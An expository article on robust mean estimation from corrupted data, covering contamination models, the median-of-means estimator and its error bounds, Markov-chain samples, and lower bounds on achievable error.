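# Robust mean estimation from corrupted data, and what changes when the samples come from a Markov chain

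## What does a high-probability guarantee promise, and what counts as corruption?

Robust mean estimation is the study of how to estimate an average from data containing wild or falsified values. The ordinary average is the best estimator for well-behaved data, but it fails when a process occasionally produces a genuine but enormous value, or when some observations are wrong because a sensor broke or somebody tampered with the record. Statisticians have worked on the second problem since about 1960, when John Tukey published a survey of sampling from contaminated distributions. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, first published in 1964, Huber (1992) studied normal data mixed with a contaminant and found estimators, intermediate between the average and the median, that are the most robust of their kind in large samples.

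Nearly all of this theory assumes that the observations are independent, but data recorded over time seldom are. Researchers have therefore recently sought the same guarantees for observations from a single run of a Markov chain, a random process that moves from state to state. Much of this work grew out of reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards it collects and someone may falsify a few of them.

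### The guarantee

A distribution assigns probabilities to the values that an observation X may take. Its mean μ is the average of those values, each weighted by its probability. Its variance σ² is the mean squared distance from μ, and the square root σ, the standard deviation, measures the spread in the same units as the data. Observations X₁, …, X_N are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if they all follow the same distribution and knowing some of them does not change the probabilities for the rest. An estimator is any rule, such as the sample mean, that turns the observations into a guess μ̂ of the unknown μ.

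The guarantees in this field all have the same form: with probability at least 1−δ, the error |μ̂ − μ| is at most r. Here δ is the failure probability, taken over the random draw of the sample. If many laboratories each drew their own N observations and applied the same rule, at most about a fraction δ of them would miss μ by more than r. The guarantee does not limit how large those misses can be. It holds at the actual sample size N, whereas the central limit theorem describes only the limit as the sample size grows. It also holds for every distribution in a stated class, such as all distributions with variance σ².

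Older work mostly judged estimators by their mean squared error, which for the sample mean is σ²/N for any distribution with variance σ². Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, object that this average can mislead because it may not reflect the typical error when errors are spread out. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, gives one reason this problem went unnoticed for so long. The normal distribution is already the worst case under mean squared error, so nobody saw a need to improve on the sample mean for other distributions.

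Some applications need δ to be as small as one in a million because a single large mistake is unacceptable. The more common reason is that people compute many estimates and need all of them to be right at once. If each of M estimates fails with probability at most δ/M, then the chance that any of them fails is at most δ (statisticians call this the union bound). Catoni considers choosing 10 parameters out of 100. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose, so an overall failure probability of 5% requires roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for each comparison. Learning algorithms that re-estimate something at every step need a small δ for the same reason. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, estimate one mean per feature at each step of a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with 10 features and 10,000 steps their choice of δ comes to 10⁻⁹.

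### What the sample mean can promise

When only the variance σ² of a distribution is known, the standard tool is Chebyshev's inequality, which says that the probability that X lies further than t from the mean μ is at most σ²/t². Every value further than t from μ contributes at least t² times its probability to the variance, so those probabilities cannot add up to more than σ²/t². The sample mean of N independent observations has variance σ²/N, because independent errors partly cancel. Setting σ²/(Nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives the guarantee that, with probability at least 1−δ, the sample mean is within σ/√(Nδ) of μ.

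The guarantee is much stronger for normal data. The tails of the normal distribution fall off like e^(−x²/2), and the sample mean of normal data is also normal, so with probability at least 1−δ it lies within σ√(2 log(2/δ)/N) of μ, where log is the natural logarithm. This error is of order σ√(log(1/δ)/N), which is known as the sub-Gaussian error rate. No estimator does better than the sample mean on normal data when only the variance is known, a classical result that Catoni reproves.

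Both bounds shrink like 1/√N. They part ways over δ, as the figures for N = 10,000 make plain.

| Failure probability δ | Chebyshev, σ/√(Nδ) | Sub-Gaussian rate, σ√(log(1/δ)/N) | Normal data with constants, σ√(2 log(2/δ)/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045σ | 0.017σ | 0.027σ |
| 0.001 | 0.316σ | 0.026σ | 0.039σ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10σ | 0.037σ | 0.054σ |

At δ = 0.05 the difference is too small to justify a new theory. At δ = 10⁻⁶, Chebyshev's error bound for ten thousand observations is 10σ, which is useless. To guarantee an error within 0.1σ at the same δ, Chebyshev's bound requires 100 million observations, while the normal bound requires about 2,900. Lugosi and Mendelson describe Chebyshev's dependence on δ as exponentially worse, since the bound contains 1/δ where log(1/δ) is achievable.

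Chebyshev's inequality is crude, so one might suspect that the proof is at fault and the sample mean is fine. Catoni ruled this out. For any N and any δ up to 1/e (about 0.37), there is a distribution with variance σ² for which the sample mean misses by at least

σ/√(Nδ) · (1 − eδ/N)^((N−1)/2)

with probability at least δ. The second factor is nearly 1: for N = 10,000 and δ = 0.001 it is 0.9986. With nothing but a finite variance to go on, no cleverer analysis of the sample mean can do essentially better than Chebyshev.

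The distribution behind this result has only three values. For N = 10,000 and a target error of 10σ, let X equal +100,000σ or −100,000σ with probability 5 × 10⁻¹¹ each, and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0, and the variance is 10⁻¹⁰ × (100,000σ)² = σ², as required. Almost every sample of 10,000 consists entirely of zeros, so the sample mean is exactly right. But with probability just under 10⁻⁶, the sample contains one of the large values, and dividing it by 10,000 leaves an error of 10σ.

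This is a worst case, in which the bad distribution depends on N and δ. For any fixed distribution with finite variance, the central limit theorem makes the sample mean behave like a normal variable as N grows, and Catoni suggests that this is partly why the weakness went unnoticed. A finite fourth moment also allows a much tighter bound. The kurtosis κ is the mean of (X−μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴, and it equals 3 for normal data. Catoni's upper bound for the sample mean then has a heavy-tail term of order σ(κ/(N³δ))^(1/4). With κ = 10, N = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the whole bound is about 0.12σ, compared with 10σ from the variance alone. Still, the sample mean can lose accuracy on less extreme distributions too. In simulations with mixtures of two or three normal distributions and samples of 100 to 2,000, Catoni found that an estimator that damps large observations could narrow confidence intervals by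 more than 25%.

This matters for heavy-tailed distributions. The k-th moment of X is the mean of |X|^k, and *On Catoni's M-Estimation* (Li, 2022) defines a heavy-tailed distribution as one with finite moments of low order only, usually between 2 and 3. For example, if the probability of a value beyond t falls like t^(−2.5), the variance is finite but the third moment is infinite, so Chebyshev's inequality applies and the kurtosis bound does not. Some estimators reach the sub-Gaussian rate even in this case, including the median of means, which splits the data into blocks, averages each block, and reports the median of those averages.

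### One bad value is enough

Heavy tails occasionally make the sample mean inaccurate, whereas corruption can do so every time. Adding N·c to one of N observations moves the sample mean by exactly c, so with 10,000 observations, one entry that is too large by 50,000 shifts the mean by 5. Collecting more data does not help, because whoever falsifies the entry can choose a bigger number. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call this reliance on clean data the Achilles heel of the sample mean. Deleting an observation does much less harm than inserting one. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* points out that a single deletion moves the mean far only if the deleted value was extreme.

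Corruption and heavy tails are different problems, but they can look the same in the data. A value of 50,000 may be corrupted or a genuine draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, and nobody can tell which without some assumption about the clean data. The usual assumption here is that the clean data has finite variance, which limits how much rare values can contribute to the true mean.

Theorists imagine an adversary who can corrupt at most a fraction ε of the data, called the corruption fraction. A guarantee against the worst such adversary also covers broken sensors, copying errors and any other mishap that affects no more than that fraction. The fraction must be below one half, because an adversary who controls half the sample can make data from distribution A and data from distribution B look like the same even mixture of the two (Bahng and Zhang, 2026, *Robust Statistics*, lecture notes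 from a course at MIT).

### Who picks the places, and who picks the values

**Huber contamination.** The adversary chooses a distribution Q. Each observation is drawn separately, from the true distribution D with probability 1−ε and from Q with probability ε, so the observed data follow the mixture (1−ε)D + εQ. The adversary cannot choose which observations are corrupted, and in the basic version it chooses Q without seeing the clean sample.

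Under **additive contamination**, the statistician receives (1−ε)N clean, independent draws from D and εN arbitrary points. In the adaptive version, the adversary sees the clean points first and can coordinate the false ones, which Huber's adversary cannot do. The additive adversary cannot selectively remove clean points. de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, model this by treating the lost observations as discarded at random, so the remaining clean points are still an independent sample.

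Under **strong contamination**, the adversary inspects all N clean observations and may also know which estimator the statistician will use. It then replaces up to εN observations with arbitrary numbers. Bahng and Zhang present this as a natural model of data poisoning, in which an attacker reads a training set and inserts malicious entries.

| Model | Who picks the places | Who picks the values | What the adversary sees first |
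|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | Chance, one coin per observation | The adversary, through a distribution Q | The true distribution, not the sample |
| Additive (adaptive) | Chance | The adversary, point by point | The clean points that remain |
| Strong | The adversary | The adversary, point by point | The whole clean sample |

An adversary who can choose which values to replace can erase rare observations that determine the mean. Let X equal 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so that μ = 0.1, and draw 10,000 observations. About 100 of them are tens. With ε = 0.02, a strong adversary may replace 200 values, which is almost certainly enough to turn every ten into a zero and leave the statistician with only zeros. Under Huber contamination with the same ε, about 98 of the 100 tens survive, because values are replaced at random, regardless of their size. Huber's adversary can still do damage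 by adding false tens or false millions.

Huber contamination also counts as additive, because the coin ignores the values. The survivors are a smaller clean sample, to which the adversary has added points. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) extends the point to an "oblivious" adversary, who must choose both the positions to corrupt and the values to put there before the data are drawn. With i.i.d. observations, choosing positions without seeing the data amounts to choosing them at random.

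A guarantee against the strong adversary carries over to Huber contamination almost unchanged. The coins may corrupt more than εN observations, but rarely many more. With N = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is about 10, so more than 200 corrupted observations practically never occur. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives the general argument that, for large samples, an estimator built for the stronger model needs only a slightly larger ε. However, a theorem for Huber contamination may fail against an adversary who has read the data.

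Whether the statistician needs more samples against the stronger adversary depends on the task. For estimating the mean of a high-dimensional normal distribution, Canonne and colleagues report that the required sample size is the same, up to constant factors, whether or not the adversary sees the data. For testing whether that mean is zero, they proved that an adversary who sees the data forces strictly larger samples over a wide range of settings. The common belief that protection against stronger adversaries requires no extra samples is therefore wrong for testing, at least with independent data.

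Papers use the names of these corruption models inconsistently. Bahng and Zhang use "Huber contamination" as another name for the strong model, which almost no one else does. The "strong" adversary in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* only adds points. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) keeps Huber's coin flips but gives each observation its own probability of corruption and lets the adversary choose the false values after seeing the clean ones. For any theorem in this area, it is safest to check who picks the corrupted observations and who picks their values.

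### Observations from a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which the odds for the next state depend only on the present one. Take a server that is either quiet or busy in each minute. After a quiet minute the next is quiet with probability 0.9 and busy with probability 0.1. After a busy minute the next is quiet with probability 0.3 and busy with probability 0.7. The transition matrix P collects these numbers, with one row for each present state:

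| Now | Next: quiet | Next: busy |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Busy | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The stationary distribution π is the distribution over states that one step of the chain leaves unchanged. The probability flowing from quiet to busy must therefore equal the probability flowing back, so 0.1 × π(quiet) = 0.3 × π(busy). Since the two probabilities add up to 1, π(quiet) = 0.75 and π(busy) = 0.25. Over a long run, the server is quiet three quarters of the time. A chain on a finite set of states has exactly one stationary distribution if it can get from every state to every other. Maity and Mitra assume that the chain can do this, and that its returns to a state are not limited to multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one.

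Suppose we measure the server's response time once a minute, and it averages 20 milliseconds when the server is quiet and 100 when it is busy, with noise of standard deviation 10 in both states. The stationary mean is the average response time when the states occur in their stationary proportions, which is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 40 milliseconds. The variance of a single reading is 1,200 from the switching between states plus 100 from the noise, so σ is about 36.

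Maity and Mitra consider a single run of the chain, X₁, …, X_N, starting from a state drawn from π. In state x, the clean reading has mean F(x) and variance ρ². F is bounded, but the noise need not have light tails. Under Huber contamination, a draw from an unknown distribution Q replaces the clean reading with probability ε at each step, but the chain is unaffected. The statistician must estimate the mean of F under π from the N readings, again with failure probability at most δ.

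The sample mean fails here as it did before. If the adversary reports 10,000 milliseconds in 1% of the minutes, the average of the server's readings settles near 0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 139.6 milliseconds, however long the run lasts. The clean readings still all have the same distribution, with mean 40, because the chain starts from π, but they are no longer independent. After a busy minute the expected next reading is 76 milliseconds, and after a quiet one it is 28.

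## How does the median of means work, and how much corruption can it take?

A method for dependent readings, such as the server's, should already work for independent ones, and the simplest such method is the median of means. It splits N observations into K blocks of B = N/K, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. Suppose nine readings fall into three blocks: 4, 6, 5, then 5, 900, 4, then 6, 5, 7. The block averages are 5, 303 and 6, so the median of means is 6, while the ordinary average of all nine readings is about 105. The 900 doesn't distort the plain median, 5, either, but the plain median estimates the middle of the distribution, which can be far from the mean if the distribution is lopsided. Averaging within blocks first brings the middle closer to the mean.

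Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025) point out in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* that the statistician has only K to choose and that the running time is almost proportional to N. If K does not divide N, a few leftover observations can go unused.

Researchers discovered the method independently several times. Lovas and Tukora (2026), in *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means*, trace it to Nemirovsky and Yudin, who introduced it in 1983 for optimization with noisy measurements. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani rediscovered it in 1986 for approximate counting. A decade later it appeared in work on data streams, in the paper now available as Alon, Matias and Szegedy (2002), *The space complexity of approximating the frequency moments*. They wanted to estimate statistics of a long sequence, such as the sum of the squared counts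 of its items, in one pass and with little memory. Their algorithm makes many rough random estimates, averages them in groups, and outputs the median of the averages. The groups are large enough for each average to be accurate with probability at least 7/8, and a number of groups proportional to log(1/δ) brings the failure probability of the median down to δ. Group size thus controls accuracy, and the number of groups controls confidence. The groups are independent because the algorithm draws its own random numbers, whereas someone working with collected data has to assume independence.

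### From mostly good blocks to a good median

The standard proof, which Lugosi and Mendelson give in a few lines, needs only independent observations with mean μ and variance σ².

1. The average of a block has mean μ and variance σ²/B. Call a block good if its average lies within 2σ/√B of μ, and bad otherwise. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block is bad with probability at most (σ²/B)/(4σ²/B) = 1/4.
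2. If the median of the averages lies more than 2σ/√B above μ, then so do at least half of the averages, and the same holds below μ. The median can therefore miss by more than 2σ/√B only if at least K/2 blocks are bad.
3. The expected number of bad blocks is at most K/4, so a failure requires at least K/4 more bad blocks than expected. Hoeffding's inequality covers this case. Given K independent events of probability p each, the share of them that occur exceeds p by t or more with probability at most e^(−2Kt²). With t = 1/4, this is e^(−K/8).

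If K is 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, the last probability is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most 2σ/√B, or about σ√(32 log(1/δ)/N). This is the sub-Gaussian error rate with a larger constant, and it holds for every distribution with finite variance.

The proof uses independence between blocks in step 3 and independence within each block in step 1, where it gives the variance σ²/B. If the blocks could go bad together, the expected number of bad blocks would only guarantee that the probability of at least half being bad is at most 1/2, however many blocks there are. Lovas and Tukora work with dependent data, so they had to replace Hoeffding's inequality.

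For N = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, 8 log(1/δ) is 55.3, so K = 56. Each block has 178 observations, with 32 left over. The error bound is 2σ/√178, or 0.150σ, about half the sample mean's Chebyshev bound of 0.316σ.

| Failure probability δ | Blocks K | Block length B | Median of means, 2σ/√B | Sample mean, σ/√(Nδ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24 | 416 | 0.098σ | 0.045σ |
| 0.001 | 56 | 178 | 0.150σ | 0.316σ |
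| 10⁻⁶ | 111 | 90 | 0.211σ | 10σ |

At δ = 0.05 the sample mean has the better guarantee. The two bounds cross near δ = 0.006, and below that the sample mean's bound worsens quickly. The median of means still works on the three-valued distribution on which the sample mean failed at δ = 10⁻⁶. When one of the values of 100,000σ appears, it affects the average of only one block. All the other block averages are exactly zero, so the median is also zero.

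The proof is loose in places, so its bound overstates the typical error by a good deal. For example, if 56 independent blocks each go bad with probability 1/4, the exact probability that at least 28 do is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 9 × 10⁻⁴. Lugosi and Mendelson report a sharper result by Minsker and Strawn for distributions with a finite third moment. If K grows more slowly than √N, the error in large samples is approximately normal, with variance π/2 times that of the sample mean. So on well-behaved data the median of means needs about 57% more observations to match the sample mean's accuracy.

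The number of blocks K depends on the failure probability δ, so choosing a smaller δ changes the estimate even when the data stay the same. A finite third moment also removes this dependence, because a single K of order √N then gives the sub-Gaussian rate for all δ down to about e^(−c√N), where c is a constant. The error bound has an extra term of order ρK/(σ²N), where ρ is the mean of |X−μ|³. This term arises because the block averages are skewed, so their median differs from their mean. The same effect limits the method under corruption.

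### One corrupted sample spoils at most one block

Each observation belongs to one block, so an adversary who corrupts εN observations can change at most εN of the block averages. If K is greater than 2εN, most blocks are uncorrupted, and the median lies within the range of their averages whatever the corrupted values are. With K = 56, the method withstands up to 27 corrupted observations in 10,000, or 0.27%.

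A useful guarantee needs more than a bare majority of clean blocks. If corruption pushes 100 of 201 block averages above the rest, the median becomes the highest of the 101 untouched averages. A short proof in the appendix of *Uniform mean estimation via generic chaining* (2025) uses at least ten times as many blocks as corrupted observations, so at least nine tenths of the blocks are clean. Before corruption, each block average is within 4σ/√B of μ with probability at least 15/16. Most of the averages therefore remain close to μ after corruption, and so does the median.

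This slack requires shorter blocks, whose averages are noisier. For 1% corruption, even the minimal requirement K > 2εN forces blocks shorter than 50, however large N is. In general, the block length B must stay below 1/(2ε), so the standard deviation of a block average is at least σ√(2ε). Collecting more data produces more blocks but doesn't raise the limit on their length, because the number of corrupted observations grows in proportion to N. The part of the error that remains as N grows is the corruption bias.

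For independent data, the median of means was already known to withstand adversarial noise as well as heavy tails when Maity and Mitra described this as new in February 2025. Minsker (2018), in *Uniform bounds for robust mean estimators*, considered an adversary who inspects the clean data before adding outliers, required more than twice as many blocks as outliers, and based the analysis on the blocks that contain no outliers. Minsker's theorem covers a smoothed version of the estimator. The ordinary median minimizes the sum of the absolute distances to the block averages, while the smoothed version penalizes small distances quadratically. The smoothing matters for estimating infinitely many means at once, and Minsker remarks that the proofs extend to the ordinary median when there are finitely many.

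Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon (2020), in *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers*, then analyzed the ordinary median of means. They allowed any fraction ε of outliers below one half, with constants that grow like (1−2ε)^(−3/2) as ε approaches one half. Their error bound is of order σ√(log(1/δ)/N), but with outliers present it applies only when the failure probability δ is very small. De Juan and Mazuelas conclude that the bound misses the corruption bias, which seems too harsh because a guarantee at a very small δ also holds at every larger one. At the largest δ the theorem permits, with the number of blocks K about 2.5εN, log(1/δ)/N is about ε/4, so the 2020 bound already implies an error of order σ√ε.

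De Juan and Mazuelas added a treatment of the strong adversary, along with lower bounds and results for other classes of distributions. The strong adversary creates a difficulty for the earlier argument because it can read the data before choosing which blocks to leave alone, so the untouched blocks are no longer a fair sample of blocks. Their proof avoids this by ranking all K block averages from lowest to highest as they stood before the attack. Each average that the adversary alters can move the median by at most one place in this ranking, so the corrupted median lies within εN places of the clean one, which is a fraction εN/K = εB of the K blocks.

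Chance moves the median as well. By Hoeffding's inequality, it adds at most √(log(2/δ)/(2K)) to the displacement, except with probability δ. Let s be the sum of the two displacements, which must stay below 1/2. The estimate then lies between two quantiles of the distribution of a clean block average: the value it falls below with probability 1/2 − s, and the value it falls below with probability 1/2 + s. Chebyshev's inequality limits how far from μ these quantiles can be, so

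|μ̂ − μ| ≤ σ/√(B(1/2 − s)), where s = εB + √(log(2/δ)/(2K)).

Longer blocks make each average more precise but let the adversary corrupt a larger share of the blocks. For N = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, the following choices of K nearly minimize the bound.

| Corruption fraction ε | Corrupted observations | Blocks K | Block length B | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34 | 294 | 0.14σ |
| 0.001 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0.22σ |
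| 0.01 | 100 | 500 | 20 | 0.48σ |
| 0.05 | 500 | 2,500 | 4 | 0.98σ |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 1.35σ |

With unlimited data, the chance term vanishes, the best block length is 1/(4ε), and the bound becomes 4σ√ε. At 1% corruption, going from ten thousand observations to infinitely many lowers the bound only from 0.48σ to 0.40σ.

### The 2025 theorems for heavy tails

For distributions with finite variance, de Juan and Mazuelas set

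K = max{ log(2/δ)/(1/2 − 1/γ)², γεN },

with both terms rounded up and γ any number above 2 and at most 2.5. They prove that for every ε up to 0.4, with probability at least 1−δ,

|μ̂ − μ| ≤ C(γ) σ (√(log(2/δ)/N) + √ε).

The first term in K provides enough blocks for the confidence level, and the second keeps the corrupted blocks in the minority. K cannot exceed N, which requires about 760 observations when γ = 2.5 and δ = 0.001. The same constraint gives the tolerance of 0.4, since 2.5εN blocks fit into N observations only if ε is at most 1/2.5. When ε = 0.4, every block holds a single observation, and the estimator is the plain median.

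When N is below log(2/δ)/ε, the first term dominates and the error is of the same order as without corruption. For larger N, the error levels off at order σ√ε, and no estimator that assumes only a finite variance can improve on that order.

The theorem's bound has the right order, but its constant is too large to give usable numbers. The constant from the proof is about 135 at γ = 2.5, so for N = 10,000, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01 the bound is 17σ. De Juan and Mazuelas derive this bound from the quantile bound, which gives 0.48σ for the same case with K = 500. They say they aimed for optimal rates rather than small constants.

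Their second result drops the finite variance. Suppose only that v, the mean of |X−μ|^(1+r), is finite for some r between 0 and 1. With the same K and the same tolerance, the error is at most a constant times

v^(1/(1+r)) · [ (log(2/δ)/N)^(r/(1+r)) + ε^(r/(1+r)) ].

The proof changes only where it used Chebyshev's inequality, which requires a finite variance. It instead applies Markov's inequality to the block average's absolute error raised to the power 1+r, whose mean is known to be at most 2v/B^r. The block averages still get closer to the true mean as blocks grow, but more slowly. For r = 0.5, the corruption bias is proportional to ε^(1/3), so halving it requires an eightfold reduction in corruption, compared with fourfold when the variance is finite.

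The formula for K does not contain r, so the statistician can choose K without knowing how heavy the tails are. The tolerance also does not shrink as r decreases. Catoni's estimator, which reduces the influence of large observations, is also optimal in this setting, but de Juan and Mazuelas report that its proven tolerance falls to 0.26 at r = 0.5 and 0.16 at r = 0.1.

### Why light tails help less than they should

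With K near 2.5εN, the corruption bias can be of order σ√ε even on normal data, which have hardly any extreme values. De Juan and Mazuelas proved that for every distribution with a finite third moment, if ε is small, some attack causes an error of this order with at least a constant probability. The adversary only has to pick εN observations at random and make them enormous. Enough of them land in blocks whose means would otherwise be below average to push the median up by a fixed fraction of the ranking of block means.

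For normal data with ε = 0.01, γ = 2.5 gives blocks of 40 in large samples. An adversary who knows the blocks can move the averages of 40% of them from below the median to above it. The estimate then moves to the 90th percentile of the clean averages, which is 1.28σ/√40, or about 0.20σ, above the mean. The median of means loses the advantage of light tails because the adversary controls so many of its blocks.

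Shorter blocks reduce the error from corruption. If the block averages are roughly normal, shifting the median's rank by a fraction εB of the blocks moves the estimate by about 2.5σε√B. For normal data the best block length is therefore 1, which makes the estimator the plain median.

Skewed data prevent this. Consider the exponential distribution, which describes the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. Scaled to have mean 1, it has standard deviation 1 and a median of 0.69, because a few long waits raise the mean. Averaging makes the distribution more symmetric, but not completely. The average of a block of B samples has mean 1 but a median of about 1 − 1/(3B), so a typical block average is slightly too low. Taking the median over more blocks of the same size brings the estimate closer to this low value.

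The next table gives the error for ε = 0.01 with unlimited data, when the adversary corrupts one observation in each of the most useful blocks. The last column gives the quantile bound for an arbitrary distribution with finite variance.

| Block length B | Share of blocks spoiled | Normal data | Exponential data | Bound for any finite variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.03σ | 0.33σ | 1.43σ |
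| 5 | 5% | 0.06σ | 0.12σ | 0.67σ |
| 9 | 9% | 0.08σ | 0.11σ | 0.52σ |
| 25 | 25% | 0.13σ | 0.14σ | 0.40σ |
| 40 | 40% | 0.20σ | 0.21σ | 0.50σ |

For exponential data, the best block length is about 9. The means of shorter blocks are too skewed, and longer blocks let the adversary corrupt too large a fraction of them. In general, skewness contributes an error of order σ/B and corruption contributes one of order σε√B. These errors are equal when B is of order ε^(−2/3), and the total is then of order σε^(2/3).

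de Juan and Mazuelas proved this rate for sub-exponential distributions, whose tails fall at least as fast as those of an exponential, using K = ξε^(2/3)N blocks for a constant ξ. The upper bound also covers sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails fall at least as fast as those of a normal. It needs large samples. As they state it for ξ = 1, the theorem reaches δ = 0.001 only from about 2.6 million observations.

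They also proved that no choice of K can beat ε^(2/3) for sub-exponential distributions as a class. The attack with random enormous values causes an error of at least this order when the blocks are long. For short blocks, the skewness of an exponential distribution with its sign flipped is enough. For sub-Gaussian data, the evidence that ε^(2/3) cannot be improved is a simulation, not a proof. They drew ten million values from a half-normal distribution (the absolute values of normal data), replaced the largest ones with copies of the smallest, and varied the number of blocks. The errors never fell faster than ε^(2/3), which agrees with the argument about skewness, since a half-normal distribution is skewed.

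Other estimators do better on such data. For example, the trimmed mean has a bias of order ε√log(1/ε) for sub-Gaussian distributions. Minsker had already obtained a bias of order ε^(2/3) for the smoothed estimator in 2018 under the much weaker assumption of a finite third moment, under which no estimator can achieve a better order. So a finite third moment improves the exponent for the median of means, but lighter tails don't improve it further unless the distribution also becomes more symmetric.

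### Symmetric data

If a distribution is symmetric about its mean, so is the average of any number of independent draws from it. The median of a block average then equals μ for every block length, so the skewness error disappears. This leaves the corruption error of order σε√B, which the statistician can limit by keeping B small and constant. De Juan and Mazuelas proved that the error is of order σ(√(log(2/δ)/N) + ε) when K is a fixed share of N. At 0.01% corruption, a bias proportional to ε is a hundred times smaller than one proportional to √ε, ignoring constants.

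The result covers both normal data and Student's t distributions with finite variance, which have heavy tails. In the paper's simulation with three degrees of freedom, where the variance is finite but the third moment is not, blocks of five gave errors proportional to ε.

Symmetry is not enough, because values near the median must also be common enough that moving a few places in the ranking changes the estimate only slightly. For example, if X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the mean is 0, but the plain median is always one of the two values, and an adversary who controls a small fraction of the data can usually decide which. De Juan and Mazuelas exclude such cases by requiring the quantiles of every block average to move away from μ at most linearly near the middle. The tolerated fraction of corruption is also lower than in the heavy-tailed theorem, and is below one sixth even in the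 best case.

The bias shrinks at intermediate rates for distributions between exact symmetry and pronounced skewness. If a sub-Gaussian distribution has a density and its first m standardized moments match those of the normal distribution, where m is at least 3, the bias is of order ε^(m/(m+1)). This is ε^(3/4) for m = 3 and approaches ε as m grows.

The best number of blocks therefore depends on what the statistician assumes about the clean data, which is hard to check from corrupted data. A wrong assumption need not ruin the estimate, however. At 1% corruption, blocks of five work well for normal data, with an error of about 0.06σ in large samples, compared with 0.13σ for blocks of 25. If the data are instead heavy-tailed and skewed, the guaranteed bound on the error is 0.67σ for blocks of five, compared with 0.40σ for blocks of 25.

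## What is the smallest possible error, and which estimators reach it?

With 1% corruption, the median of means guarantees only an error of at most 0.40σ, even with unlimited data. Other estimators do better, but no amount of data can get any estimator below a certain limit. The usual way to prove such a limit is to find two distributions with different means that can produce the same data. An estimator gives the same answer for the same data, so it must be wrong about the mean of at least one of them.

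### Two distributions, one data set

Even with clean data, no estimator can beat the sub-Gaussian error rate by more than a constant factor. Lugosi and Mendelson show this in their survey with a pair of distributions. Let X equal c with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let Y equal −c with probability p and 0 otherwise. Their means are pc and −pc. If p is about log(1/δ)/N, then N draws from either distribution are all zero with probability δ. Any estimate computed from a sample of zeros is at least pc away from one of the two means, so for that distribution the estimator misses by pc or more with probability at least δ. The standard deviation σ is about c√p, so this error is about σ√p, or σ√(log(1/δ)/N).

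An adversary can deliberately produce the all-zero sample that occurs by chance with probability δ. Suppose one distribution takes the value 10 with probability p = 0.01 and is otherwise 0, and the other takes −10 with the same probability. Their means are 0.1 and −0.1, and both have standard deviation σ = 0.995. A sample of 10,000 contains about 100 nonzero values, and an adversary who may change 1% of the data can set them all to zero. Both distributions then give the same all-zero sample, so any estimate is off by at least 0.1 for one of them. The sample contains more than 100 nonzero values about half the time, but with p = 0.007 it almost never does, and the lower bound on the error drops only from 0.10σ to 0.08σ. In general, if the adversary may change a fraction ε of the data, the error is at least about σ√ε.

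Huber's adversary has to add values instead. Suppose the clean data contain +10 slightly more than 1% of the time. The adversary adds −10, and the result is 98% zeros, 1% +10 and 1% −10. If the clean data contain −10 instead, the adversary adds +10 and produces the same mixture. The limit is again about 0.10σ.

A strong adversary can force a larger error by converting values. With p = 0.02, it turns half of the +10s into −10s, or half of the −10s into +10s. Either way, it changes 1% of the data and leaves the same mixture, but the original means are now further apart, so the limit rises to 0.143σ.

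No other pair of distributions gives a higher limit. The total variation distance between two distributions is the smallest probability of a mismatch when one draws a pair of values, one from each. If changing 1% of each sample can make two distributions look alike, their total variation distance is at most q = 0.02. The values can then be paired so that they match at least 98% of the time, and the gap between the means comes only from the remaining 2%. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much such a rare event can contribute to an average, so the gap is at most 2σ√(q/(1−q)), or 0.286σ. The limit on the error is half the gap, or 0.143σ. Bahng and Zhang call a version of this result, without the constant, the fundamental lemma of robust mean estimation.

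The lemma also suggests an impractical estimator. With unlimited data and a known σ, the statistician could list every distribution that has standard deviation at most σ and lies within distance 0.01 of the observed one, then report the midpoint between the smallest and largest means on the list. The true distribution is on the list, and no two means on it are more than 0.286σ apart, so the error is at most 0.143σ. The limit at 1% corruption for distributions with finite variance is therefore 0.143σ.

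For 1% corruption and δ = 0.001, corruption matters more than chance beyond about 690 observations, where σ√ε equals σ√(log(1/δ)/N).

These limits have to refer to a failure probability because, as *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024) explains, the worst-case mean squared error under Huber contamination is infinite for every estimator. There is some chance that every observation is corrupted, and the adversary can make the false values arbitrarily large. With ε = 0.01 and N = 10,000, that chance is 10^(−20,000), so we can exclude this case from a guarantee that holds with probability 1−δ.

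### Lighter tails lower the limit

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, describe an attack that works on any distribution. The adversary finds the value that X exceeds with probability ε/2 and lowers every larger observation to that value. The statistician cannot distinguish the result from a clean sample from a distribution with a shorter upper tail, so the unavoidable error is of the order of what the missing tail contributed to the mean.

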